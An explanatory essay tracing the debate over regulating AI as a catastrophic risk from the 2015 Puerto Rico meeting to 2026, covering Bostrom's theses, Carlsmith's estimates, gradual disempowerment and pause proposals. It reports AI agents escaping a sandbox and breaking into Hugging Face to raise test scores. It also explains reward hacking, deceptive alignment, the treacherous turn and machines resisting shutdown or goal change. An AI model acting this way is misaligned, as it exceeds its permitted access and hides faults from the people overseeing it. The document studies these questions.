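# The case for regulating AI as a catastrophic risk: how it has been argued and contested since 2015

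## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Since about 2015, there has been a public dispute over whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as a catastrophic risk. Supporters hold that advanced AI systems could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, and that governments should therefore place duties on the companies that build them before the harm happens. Some opponents think the danger is unproven, some think that discussing it draws attention away from the harm AI already causes, and others suspect that the rules would mainly protect the firms that ask for them. The dispute began among a small circle of researchers and donors, but by September 2026 it had reached the president of the United States. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) describes Donald Trump dismissing fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" over a speakerphone to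 thousands of technology executives and investors.

### Terms

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. In this debate, people often use the phrase more narrowly to mean preventing catastrophe and loss of control, and switching between the two senses causes much confusion. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage, which laws define by the number of casualties or the dollar value of the damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted attack that killed fifty thousand people would be catastrophic but far from existential.

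Harm on this scale could come from misuse, accident or loss of control. In misuse, someone with bad intentions uses a capable system to help design, for example, a novel virus. In an accident, nobody intends harm but the system fails at its job, as when a self-driving car changes lanes after wrongly predicting what a nearby driver will do. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) treat accidents of this kind as the central worry of the branch of engineering concerned with machines that work around people.

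Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A partial example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own). The agents were running in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*, they found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that another company, Hugging Face, might hold material related to the test, broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. The example is only partial because people could still stop the agents. People who fear loss of control expect that they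 might not be able to stop later systems.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters because a system perfectly aligned with a terrorist is a misuse problem. Concern about misalignment is greatest for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience, imagined such a system with the single goal of making paperclips. Without malice, it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips.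 People who take such arguments seriously often ask one another for their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe.

### One chatbot under two kinds of law

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose chatbot and many others build on it. An employer uses it to rank job applicants, and a schoolchild uses it for help with algebra.

Use-based regulation applies to the hiring. The employer might have to test the rankings for bias, tell applicants that software ranked them, and have a person hear appeals. The algebra help carries few duties or none, even though it uses the same model. The rules don't depend on how powerful the model is, so the employer would have the same duties if it ranked applicants with a crude scoring program from twenty years ago.

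Risk-focused regulation applies to the company that trained the chatbot, and it can apply before the chatbot has any customers. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers often identify these models by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to test whether the model gives real help with a biological weapon, report the results to a government, admit outside auditors or, under the strictest proposals, obtain a licence. These rules do not cover what the employer later does with the chatbot.

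Each kind of law covers harms that the other misses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law on hiring, credit or medical uses would not have covered them. A small model that rejects qualified applicants falls far below any compute threshold. A legislature can adopt both kinds, and the European Union's AI Act contains rules of each. The dispute is over which should take priority and what burdens the risk-focused kind imposes.

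Some developers have also made voluntary commitments. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to add safeguards or stop if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, and a responsible scaling policy is a set of such promises. Critics of risk-focused law often warn of regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the firms they govern, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. In the United States, where some states have legislated before Congress, much of the dispute is over preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject.

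### From a research letter to a call for law

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people from universities and technology companies attended, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies, which had a scholar there. The organisers admitted no press and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's words without permission. The programme, preserved in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on the old conjecture that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. Bostrom and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, both spoke at that session. The last morning's discussion of law was mostly about liability. The organisers gave the example of a carmaker whose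 self-driving cars halve the 32,000 yearly road deaths in the United States but who then faces 16,000 lawsuits. They asked how legislation could best protect "the AI industry and consumers". The programme does not mention licences or limits for developers.

An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted over 70 first signatories, and the total later passed 11,000. The letter is short and cheerful. Its signatories call the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable" and mention danger only as "potential pitfalls". They recommend "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The letter's text, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*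 (2015), uses the word "law" once, in a list of disciplines that the research should draw on, and never uses "regulation" or "extinction". The longer document attached to the letter is darker in places, with one passage on systems that would avoid being switched off because they could not then complete their task.

Because the letter didn't ask anyone to stop or submit to anything, people who would later agree on very little could sign it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural-network methods behind today's systems. All three have since become prominent in warning about AI. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed and became well-known sceptics. Another signatory was Jen-Hsun (Jensen) Huang, chief executive of the chip maker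 Nvidia. In September 2026 he told Trump, in the call that PJ Media describes, that the predictions were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race".

Musk backed the letter with $10 million for research grants, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that same month. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, kept the tone of the first. CSER (2017) described its subject as "opportunities and challenges".

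On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island that AI needed regulation before harm occurred. Regulators normally come late, he said in the transcript printed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*: bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years an agency appears. Society can survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, which hurt some people without endangering civilisation, but he thought that with AI a reaction would come too late. He also argued that a company that pauses alone loses to rivals that carry on and has to answer to its shareholders. Regulators therefore have to impose the pause on "all the teams in the game", as Morris (2017) quoted him in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*.

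Some of the politicians present doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. Musk replied, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), that government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, a modest first step for so large a danger. He named no capability that should trigger a pause and no test by which a regulator could tell that a system was safe. Much of the later work on AI law has been an attempt to supply both. People also questioned motives from the start, and KPBS mentions critics who thought Musk was "buffing his brand".

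### The groups

The first institution to take up the fear that AI endangers the whole human species was outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden et al., he first meant to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2012. The rationalists, a largely online community devoted to clear reasoning, grew up around his writings. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, which has become a main source of money and staff for work on AI risk. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders in the early years.

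Academic AI researchers took up the question more slowly and have never agreed on it. Yampolskiy (2021) recalls in *AI Risk Skepticism* that in 2009 a panel of the field's main professional association reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Russell, Hinton and Bengio have since given the concern more credibility.

Scholars of AI ethics study harms that are already happening, mainly discrimination. One case that shaped the field was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial inequality in the software that American courts use before trial. Andrus and colleagues compared AI ethics with AI safety research and found that the first was built around fear of inequality and the second around fear of extinction, with little exchange between them. Their comparison is based on a reading of the two fields' histories rather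 than a survey, but it helps to explain why people who all want some kind of law governing AI companies so often oppose one another.

Company leaders warn about the technology they are building. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that building AI too fast "is reckless", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the pace needs to slow. Yet leading American developers have argued that regulation would make it harder for them to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's going to be fine* (2026).

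Many investors want fewer duties on developers, and so do many developers of open-source AI, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Open-source developers face a particular difficulty because they cannot recall a model after releasing it or monitor what others do with it. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, blames alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

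The Los Angeles Times found lawmakers in both parties alarmed about AI. An industry source told the paper that most of Trump's administration was "accelerationist", meaning in favour of building AI as fast as possible, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the most worried. This account of the administration rests on one anonymous source. Trump himself has said on the record that "It's going to be fine."

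### What to call it

The cause has no agreed name. Yudkowsky began with "Friendly AI", Bostrom wrote of "the control problem", and the organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting preferred "beneficial AI". In *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its first full year, Conn (2015) welcomed news that the "beneficial AI movement" had gone mainstream.

People disagree about who coined the term "alignment". *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014. In another online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one participant recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI that year, and that MIRI dropped "value" so that nobody would mistake one part of the problem for the whole. Another participant asked Russell in person and reported that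 he denied coining the term. The credit therefore depends on people's memories, though the earliest texts anyone has found all date from 2014. The term became popular in 2018, when researchers opened the Alignment Forum website.

"AI safety" is a broader term, and people have used it to mean different things. Yudkowsky came to think it had expanded to cover less important problems, and proposed the deliberately awkward "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. Britain and the United States put "safety" in the names of new government institutes in 2023 and removed it in 2025.

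"Doomer" is mostly a label that outsiders apply. TechTarget found it more common as an insult than as a self-description, and quoted a source who had never heard anyone in AI safety adopt it. Some people who dislike the word object less that it is rude than that it turns a revisable estimate into membership of a tribe. Its meaning also varies, with some using it for people whose P(doom) is above 80 per cent and others for anyone who worries at all. Sympathetic writers use it anyway. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Russell responds to the charge that doomers always think disaster is around the corner by saying that their case "isn't about imminence". By September 2026 the word had entered national politics. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote of Trump's "war on AI doomers", and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported an effort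 to cast Amodei as the face of "doomerism".

Both sides have labels for their opponents. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist firmly on the worried side, collected dozens of insults sceptics have aimed at people who share his view, including "luddite", "technopanic" and "paranoid". In the same paper he calls the more extreme sceptics "AI risk deniers", a phrase he had used since 2015, and compares them to people who deny climate change. The comparison implies that the science is settled, but he concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, since they do not exist and nobody can test them.

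### Turning points

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico meeting and publishes an open letter that asks for research. |
| January 2017 | AI researchers and company leaders meet again at Asilomar, California. |
| July 2017 | Musk asks US governors to regulate AI before harm occurs. |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. |
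| May 2023 | Leading researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force. |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. |
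| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers. |
| Autumn 2025 | A Future of Life Institute statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face. |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace of development, and Trump calls the warnings a hoax. |

The participants hold five main positions:

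- Governments should stop the development of superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to think it safe.
- Development may continue, but only under conditions such as tests, audits and safeguards that tighten as models grow more capable.
- The argument for catastrophe is too speculative to make law on.
- Law should deal first with the harms that AI does to people now.
- Rules built around catastrophe would cost innovation and concentrate power in a few companies or in the state.

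## The case for treating AI as a catastrophic risk, and how it was revised

### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the version of the argument that most later writers defend or attack. The argument's premises are that intelligence and goals can vary independently, that most goals give a machine reason to seek resources and resist shutdown, and that machine capability may increase too fast for anyone to respond.

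Bostrom had worked out the premises about goals two years earlier, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" narrowly there, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever those ends are. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

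The thesis implies that a machine clever enough to be dangerous wouldn't necessarily be wise enough to see why it shouldn't harm people. Bostrom can hold this even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound by them, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. But the thesis concerns only what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, points out that Bostrom answers critics by supposing a machine that "could be" programmed with stable, overwhelming goals. That doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

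Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer work towards the present one. It has a reason to acquire money, energy and computers because they help with nearly everything. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might rewrite its own goals to win a trading partner's trust.

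A machine with such reasons is no great threat if people can simply unplug it, so the book also needed a premise about speed. Bostrom wrote the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by the difficulty of further improvement, R:

dI/dt = O / R

If human engineers do the work, and both O and the difficulty of improvement stay constant, intelligence rises linearly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, O grows with intelligence, and the growth becomes exponential. But if difficulty rises in step with intelligence, it cancels the growth in O, and intelligence rises linearly again. The premise therefore depends on how soon the easy improvements run out, which nobody could measure in 2014. Bostrom judged that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

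After a jump like that, earlier tests would offer little protection, because a machine too weak to win a conflict has reason to behave well until it is strong enough, and then turn against people. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn". People would also have had no smaller disaster to learn from.

### Ordinary failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the machine-learning researchers Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to discuss the risks of AI without relying on superintelligence. They thought that extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and wrote instead about accidents that arise from poor design. They expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. Dario Amodei, the lead author, was then at Google Brain and now heads Anthropic.

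Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for a room without visible mess, it may switch off its own camera or hide the mess. It may knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker. It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or bring habits that are safe in an office to a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. Because its owners can't check every decision, it has to learn from little feedback that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone.

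The obvious fixes fail. If designers penalise the robot for every change to the room, it has reason to stop other people from moving things too. They might instead penalise it for having influence, but one standard measure counts how much information an agent's choice of action carries about the future state of its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

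Amodei and colleagues gave researchers experiments they could run at once, but the change of subject weakened the case for regulation. A company whose robot hides the rubbish has a commercial reason to fix it, even without a new law. They did expect such faults to matter more as systems gained autonomy, since a system that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct. But they did not try to show how the faults might add up to a catastrophe, so anyone who wanted to regulate AI as a catastrophic risk still had to make that connection.

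### An objection from inside

Ben Garfinkel made the best-known criticism from within the movement. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. In 2020 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a long interview with him. In *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, Garfinkel says that in the interview he went through various arguments for prioritising work on AI over other causes.

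His main objection was that the classic arguments depended on a sudden jump in capability, with a single system going from harmless to unstoppable before anyone could react. If capability grows over years and across many systems, people should see lesser versions of each problem first and will have time and motive to fix them.

He also doubted that goals and abilities are as separable in practice as they are in the orthogonality thesis. Much of the work of making a household robot capable is getting it to do what the household wants, so engineers don't build a highly capable robot first and choose its purpose afterward. Nor can anyone infer much from the fact that *most possible* goals would be dangerous, since developers don't pick goals at random.

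Garfinkel thought the published arguments for the danger were weaker than many people in the movement supposed, though he did not conclude that the danger was imaginary. He also warned that people who had missed problems with the old arguments for so long should worry about their ability to judge new ones.

Many defenders dropped the claim of a sudden jump, but they then had to explain why people would not correct the smaller failures that came first. In later versions of the argument, they gave technical reasons, such as systems that conceal their faults, and social reasons, above all competition between developers. The social reasons gave law a much larger part in the argument than it had in 2014.

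### A restatement for deep learning

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, conceded that most earlier writers had argued in abstract terms, without grounding their claims in modern machine learning. Ngo and his colleagues started from how companies train chatbots. A company first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of data. People then rate its outputs, and further training pushes the network towards outputs that earn high ratings. The authors imagined the same method producing a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

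The problem arises because raters reward what looks good to them. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Earning the reward without doing the job is called reward hacking. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face to get material that would raise their test scores.

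Reward hacking becomes harder to catch when a system has situational awareness, meaning it can use knowledge of what it is, how people train it and which behaviour they check. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions that Ngo and colleagues asked about a model's own design and training. A system with more of this knowledge could limit its misbehaviour to cases where it predicts nobody will notice. Punishing the misbehaviour that people catch may then train it to misbehave more subtly.

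The next step in the argument concerns the goals that AI systems learn. In a toy environment, researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers later made them plentiful, the program skilfully went on collecting far more than it could use. It had learned to collect keys, which led to reward in training but no longer did once it had more than enough. Ngo and colleagues expect advanced systems to acquire such goals on a larger scale. For example, if raters sometimes hold false beliefs, a system gets more reward for being convincing than for telling the truth.

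The paper applies instrumental convergence to training. A system with a misaligned long-term goal and enough understanding of its situation has two reasons to behave well while its developers watch. Good behaviour makes them more likely to deploy it, and it also protects the goal from correction, since training mainly alters behaviour that scores badly. The paper calls this deceptive alignment, and it provides a mechanism for Bostrom's treacherous turn.

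This partly answers Garfinkel's point about possible goals, because it gives reasons why the training methods in use might favour bad ones, but it is still a chain of conjectures. The authors claim only that goal-directed planning would become much more extensive, not that the networks of their day already had goals in the required sense. They draw some support from a theorem, proved by earlier researchers, that in many simple environments the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend towards states that keep many options open. The theorem doesn't directly cover a company's training run, which neither uses random rewards nor produces ideal strategies.

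### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six steps and assigned a probability to each, so that critics could say which steps they disputed. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has heavily funded work on AI risk, and it circulated more widely in 2022. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

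Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it coming true, and the deadline for every step is 2070. The two right-hand columns are calculated from his figures.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
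| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps.

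The two steps he rates at 40%, on the difficulty of alignment and on whether the damage grows into total loss of control, lower the result most. Doubling the alignment estimate to 80% raises the result to 10.3%, while cutting it to 10% lowers the result to 1.3%. A reader in 2026 who considers the first two steps settled and keeps his other estimates gets 9.9%.

Small differences of temperament also compound, so two people can reach estimates forty times apart without disagreeing sharply about any single step. A person who assigns every step a probability of about 86% arrives at an overall probability of 40%, while a person who assigns every step about 46% arrives at 1%. Carlsmith found roughly this range when he tried high and low values of his own.

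Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance to a trillion-dollar loss growing into a total one because the gap is so wide; a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also expects market pressure, regulation and "warning shots", which are smaller failures that frighten people into action. But he doubts that countries will coordinate well, and he expects the least careful developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest. This is his answer to Garfinkel's question, and he says outright that he does not regard a sudden jump as essential to it.

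Carlsmith acknowledges weaknesses in his estimate. He talks about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, most of whom already worry about it. He also feels that the whole story is "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Adding steps to the argument tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Yudkowsky has called this error the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six steps.

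*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his premises as a closely related list of claims and examined the evidence for some of them. That is probably the best use of the list. The 5% is one thoughtful person's judgement rather than a measurement.

### Slower routes

Carlsmith counted only catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power. Other writers have since argued that people could lose control of their future without any system seeking power.

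Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and they have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

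Suppose AI becomes the better and cheaper choice for almost every job. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions lose to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does people's spending power. The state comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and has less need of its citizens' goodwill. Companies use their new wealth to influence policy and opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse any of this. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer control the economy. In the worse one, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even as output keeps rising.

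This scenario could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so the authors conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. The argument is weakest where it assumes that voters and governments, who still hold power when the process begins, would fail to redistribute income or protect their own position in time. The authors reply that the economic and political pressures reinforce each other. That is plausible, but they support it with reasoning and analogy, since no economy has yet run without human labour.

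Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers a more general distinction. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that people rely on until a shock, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which scholars of AI ethics already study. If she is right, people who work on present harms are also working on existential risk, and part of the quarrel between the two camps is mistaken. The difficulty is that she leaves open how to tell a society that is close to collapse from one whose troubles are temporary.

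*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt about both accounts, which is that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

The slower routes to catastrophe also call for different laws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, so managing it would largely mean dealing with what happens after AI is deployed, including how society adopts it and whether people can still meet their needs. A developer's pre-release tests would not detect this kind of loss.

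### Near-certainty

Carlsmith estimated probabilities and Kasirzadeh offered hypotheses, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed very little doubt. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that any superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and cannot read or choose the goals that result. Evolution "trained" humans to seek nourishing food, and humans went on to invent artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence's drives would likewise depart from its training in ways nobody foresaw, and almost none of the possible results would allow people to survive. Engineers usually learn from failure, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

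The main objection is that the book's evidence does not justify its certainty. Developers may well be unable to specify a system's goals exactly, but an inexact goal is not necessarily lethal. Present systems already have imperfect goals, and people correct them, restrict them and use other systems to check them. The conclusion that all of this must fail depends on a sharp break between the systems that people can learn from and the first one that can kill them, which is close to the sudden jump that Garfinkel had questioned. Carlsmith's table shows how confident the authors must be at each step. If someone builds the systems, his four remaining steps multiply to about 10%. To reach 95%, each would need a probability of about 99%.

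Yudkowsky would reject the calculation as an instance of the multiple stage fallacy, and the comparison is imperfect because a superintelligence is more powerful than the systems Carlsmith describes. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess player, in which anyone can foresee the result without being able to foresee the moves. The chess analogy works if the opponent is already much stronger than us and already opposed to us. Their critics dispute whether people would let matters reach that point.

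### From risk to law

A person can accept the risk and still doubt that government should act, because companies have strong reasons of their own not to build something that destroys them. Carlsmith counts public backlash, liability and fear of personal harm among the pressures that would discourage a reckless release. Supporters of regulation argue that these pressures are too weak for a danger of this kind.

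One reason is that the developer of a frontier model collects the revenue, while almost everyone who would suffer in a catastrophe is neither its customer nor its shareholder. In Carlsmith's account, the largest loss is to people in the distant future, who cannot buy, sue or vote. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take more risk than the public would choose.

Competition makes this worse, as Musk told the governors in 2017. A safe training method may make a model slower and more expensive than a risky one does, a difference that researchers call an "alignment tax". If only one developer uses the safe method, it falls behind its competitors. A law removes that disadvantage among the developers it covers if it binds them all, but a developer in another country may still escape it.

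The harm could also be irreversible, which was Musk's reason for not waiting until it occurs, since nobody can write the rules after an extinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. The argument for law therefore doesn't depend on the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate can think the risk far too high to leave to the companies.

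The obvious alternative is liability, which lets developers proceed but makes them pay for the damage they cause. No regulator has to predict which models are dangerous, and liability may work well for moderate harms. It works less well as the harm grows. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have a model that could cause $1 trillion of damage, and a $5 billion safeguard might cut the chance of that damage by one percentage point. The safeguard would be worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company's owners, who cannot lose more than the company's value, so they would have no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover such a loss. No court would remain after a loss of control that ended civilisation, and if control were lost gradually, it would be hard to say whom to sue.

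These considerations favour duties that apply before harm occurs and, in the abrupt scenarios, placing those duties on the developer. They don't determine how strict the duties should be.

The argument entered policy in a much shorter form. In May 2023, two months after an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. It grouped extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and called for reducing the risk to be "a global priority". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Like the 2015 letter, it left open what anyone should do, but it used the word "extinction", which the earlier letter had avoided. Politicians could now cite the people building the technology for the claim that it might kill everyone. The statement could also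 support very strong measures, and *Taking control* (2023) quotes it in arguing that frontier development should take place in a secure international facility.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case for government action in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. Their co-authors included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and technology. The paper listed an irreversible loss of human control alongside malicious use and large-scale social harm, and argued that existing rules barely dealt with autonomous systems. It called on governments to act before the danger arrived, with oversight that adapts as the systems become more capable. Another co-author, David Krueger, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared eight months later and describes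 a danger that oversight of individual systems would not prevent.

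## Stop development, or set conditions on it

People who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether companies should keep building it. Some want frontier development to stop until there is good reason to think it safe. Others, including the company heads who warn about the danger, want it to continue under conditions.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies didn't act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. OpenAI had itself suggested that developers might at some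 point need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models, and the signatories argued that this point had already come.

Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories, and the total later reached 31,810. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, and no pause took place during the six months.

The request's vagueness would also have made it hard to carry out. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refers instead to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one. The request also specified six months but no safety standard for ending the pause. The signatories thought companies should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks were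 manageable, but they didn't explain what should happen if the pause ended without that confidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months would be better than nothing but far too little. He wanted to "shut it all down", and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to make large training runs less likely. He recognised that politicians would agree only if they believed their own children would otherwise die. The proposal makes sense if catastrophe is nearly certain, as he thinks. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% would find it much harder to justify a greater risk of nuclear war.

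The next large appeal had no time limit. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that people could do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supported it. The institute counts 134,015 signatures in its list of open letters.

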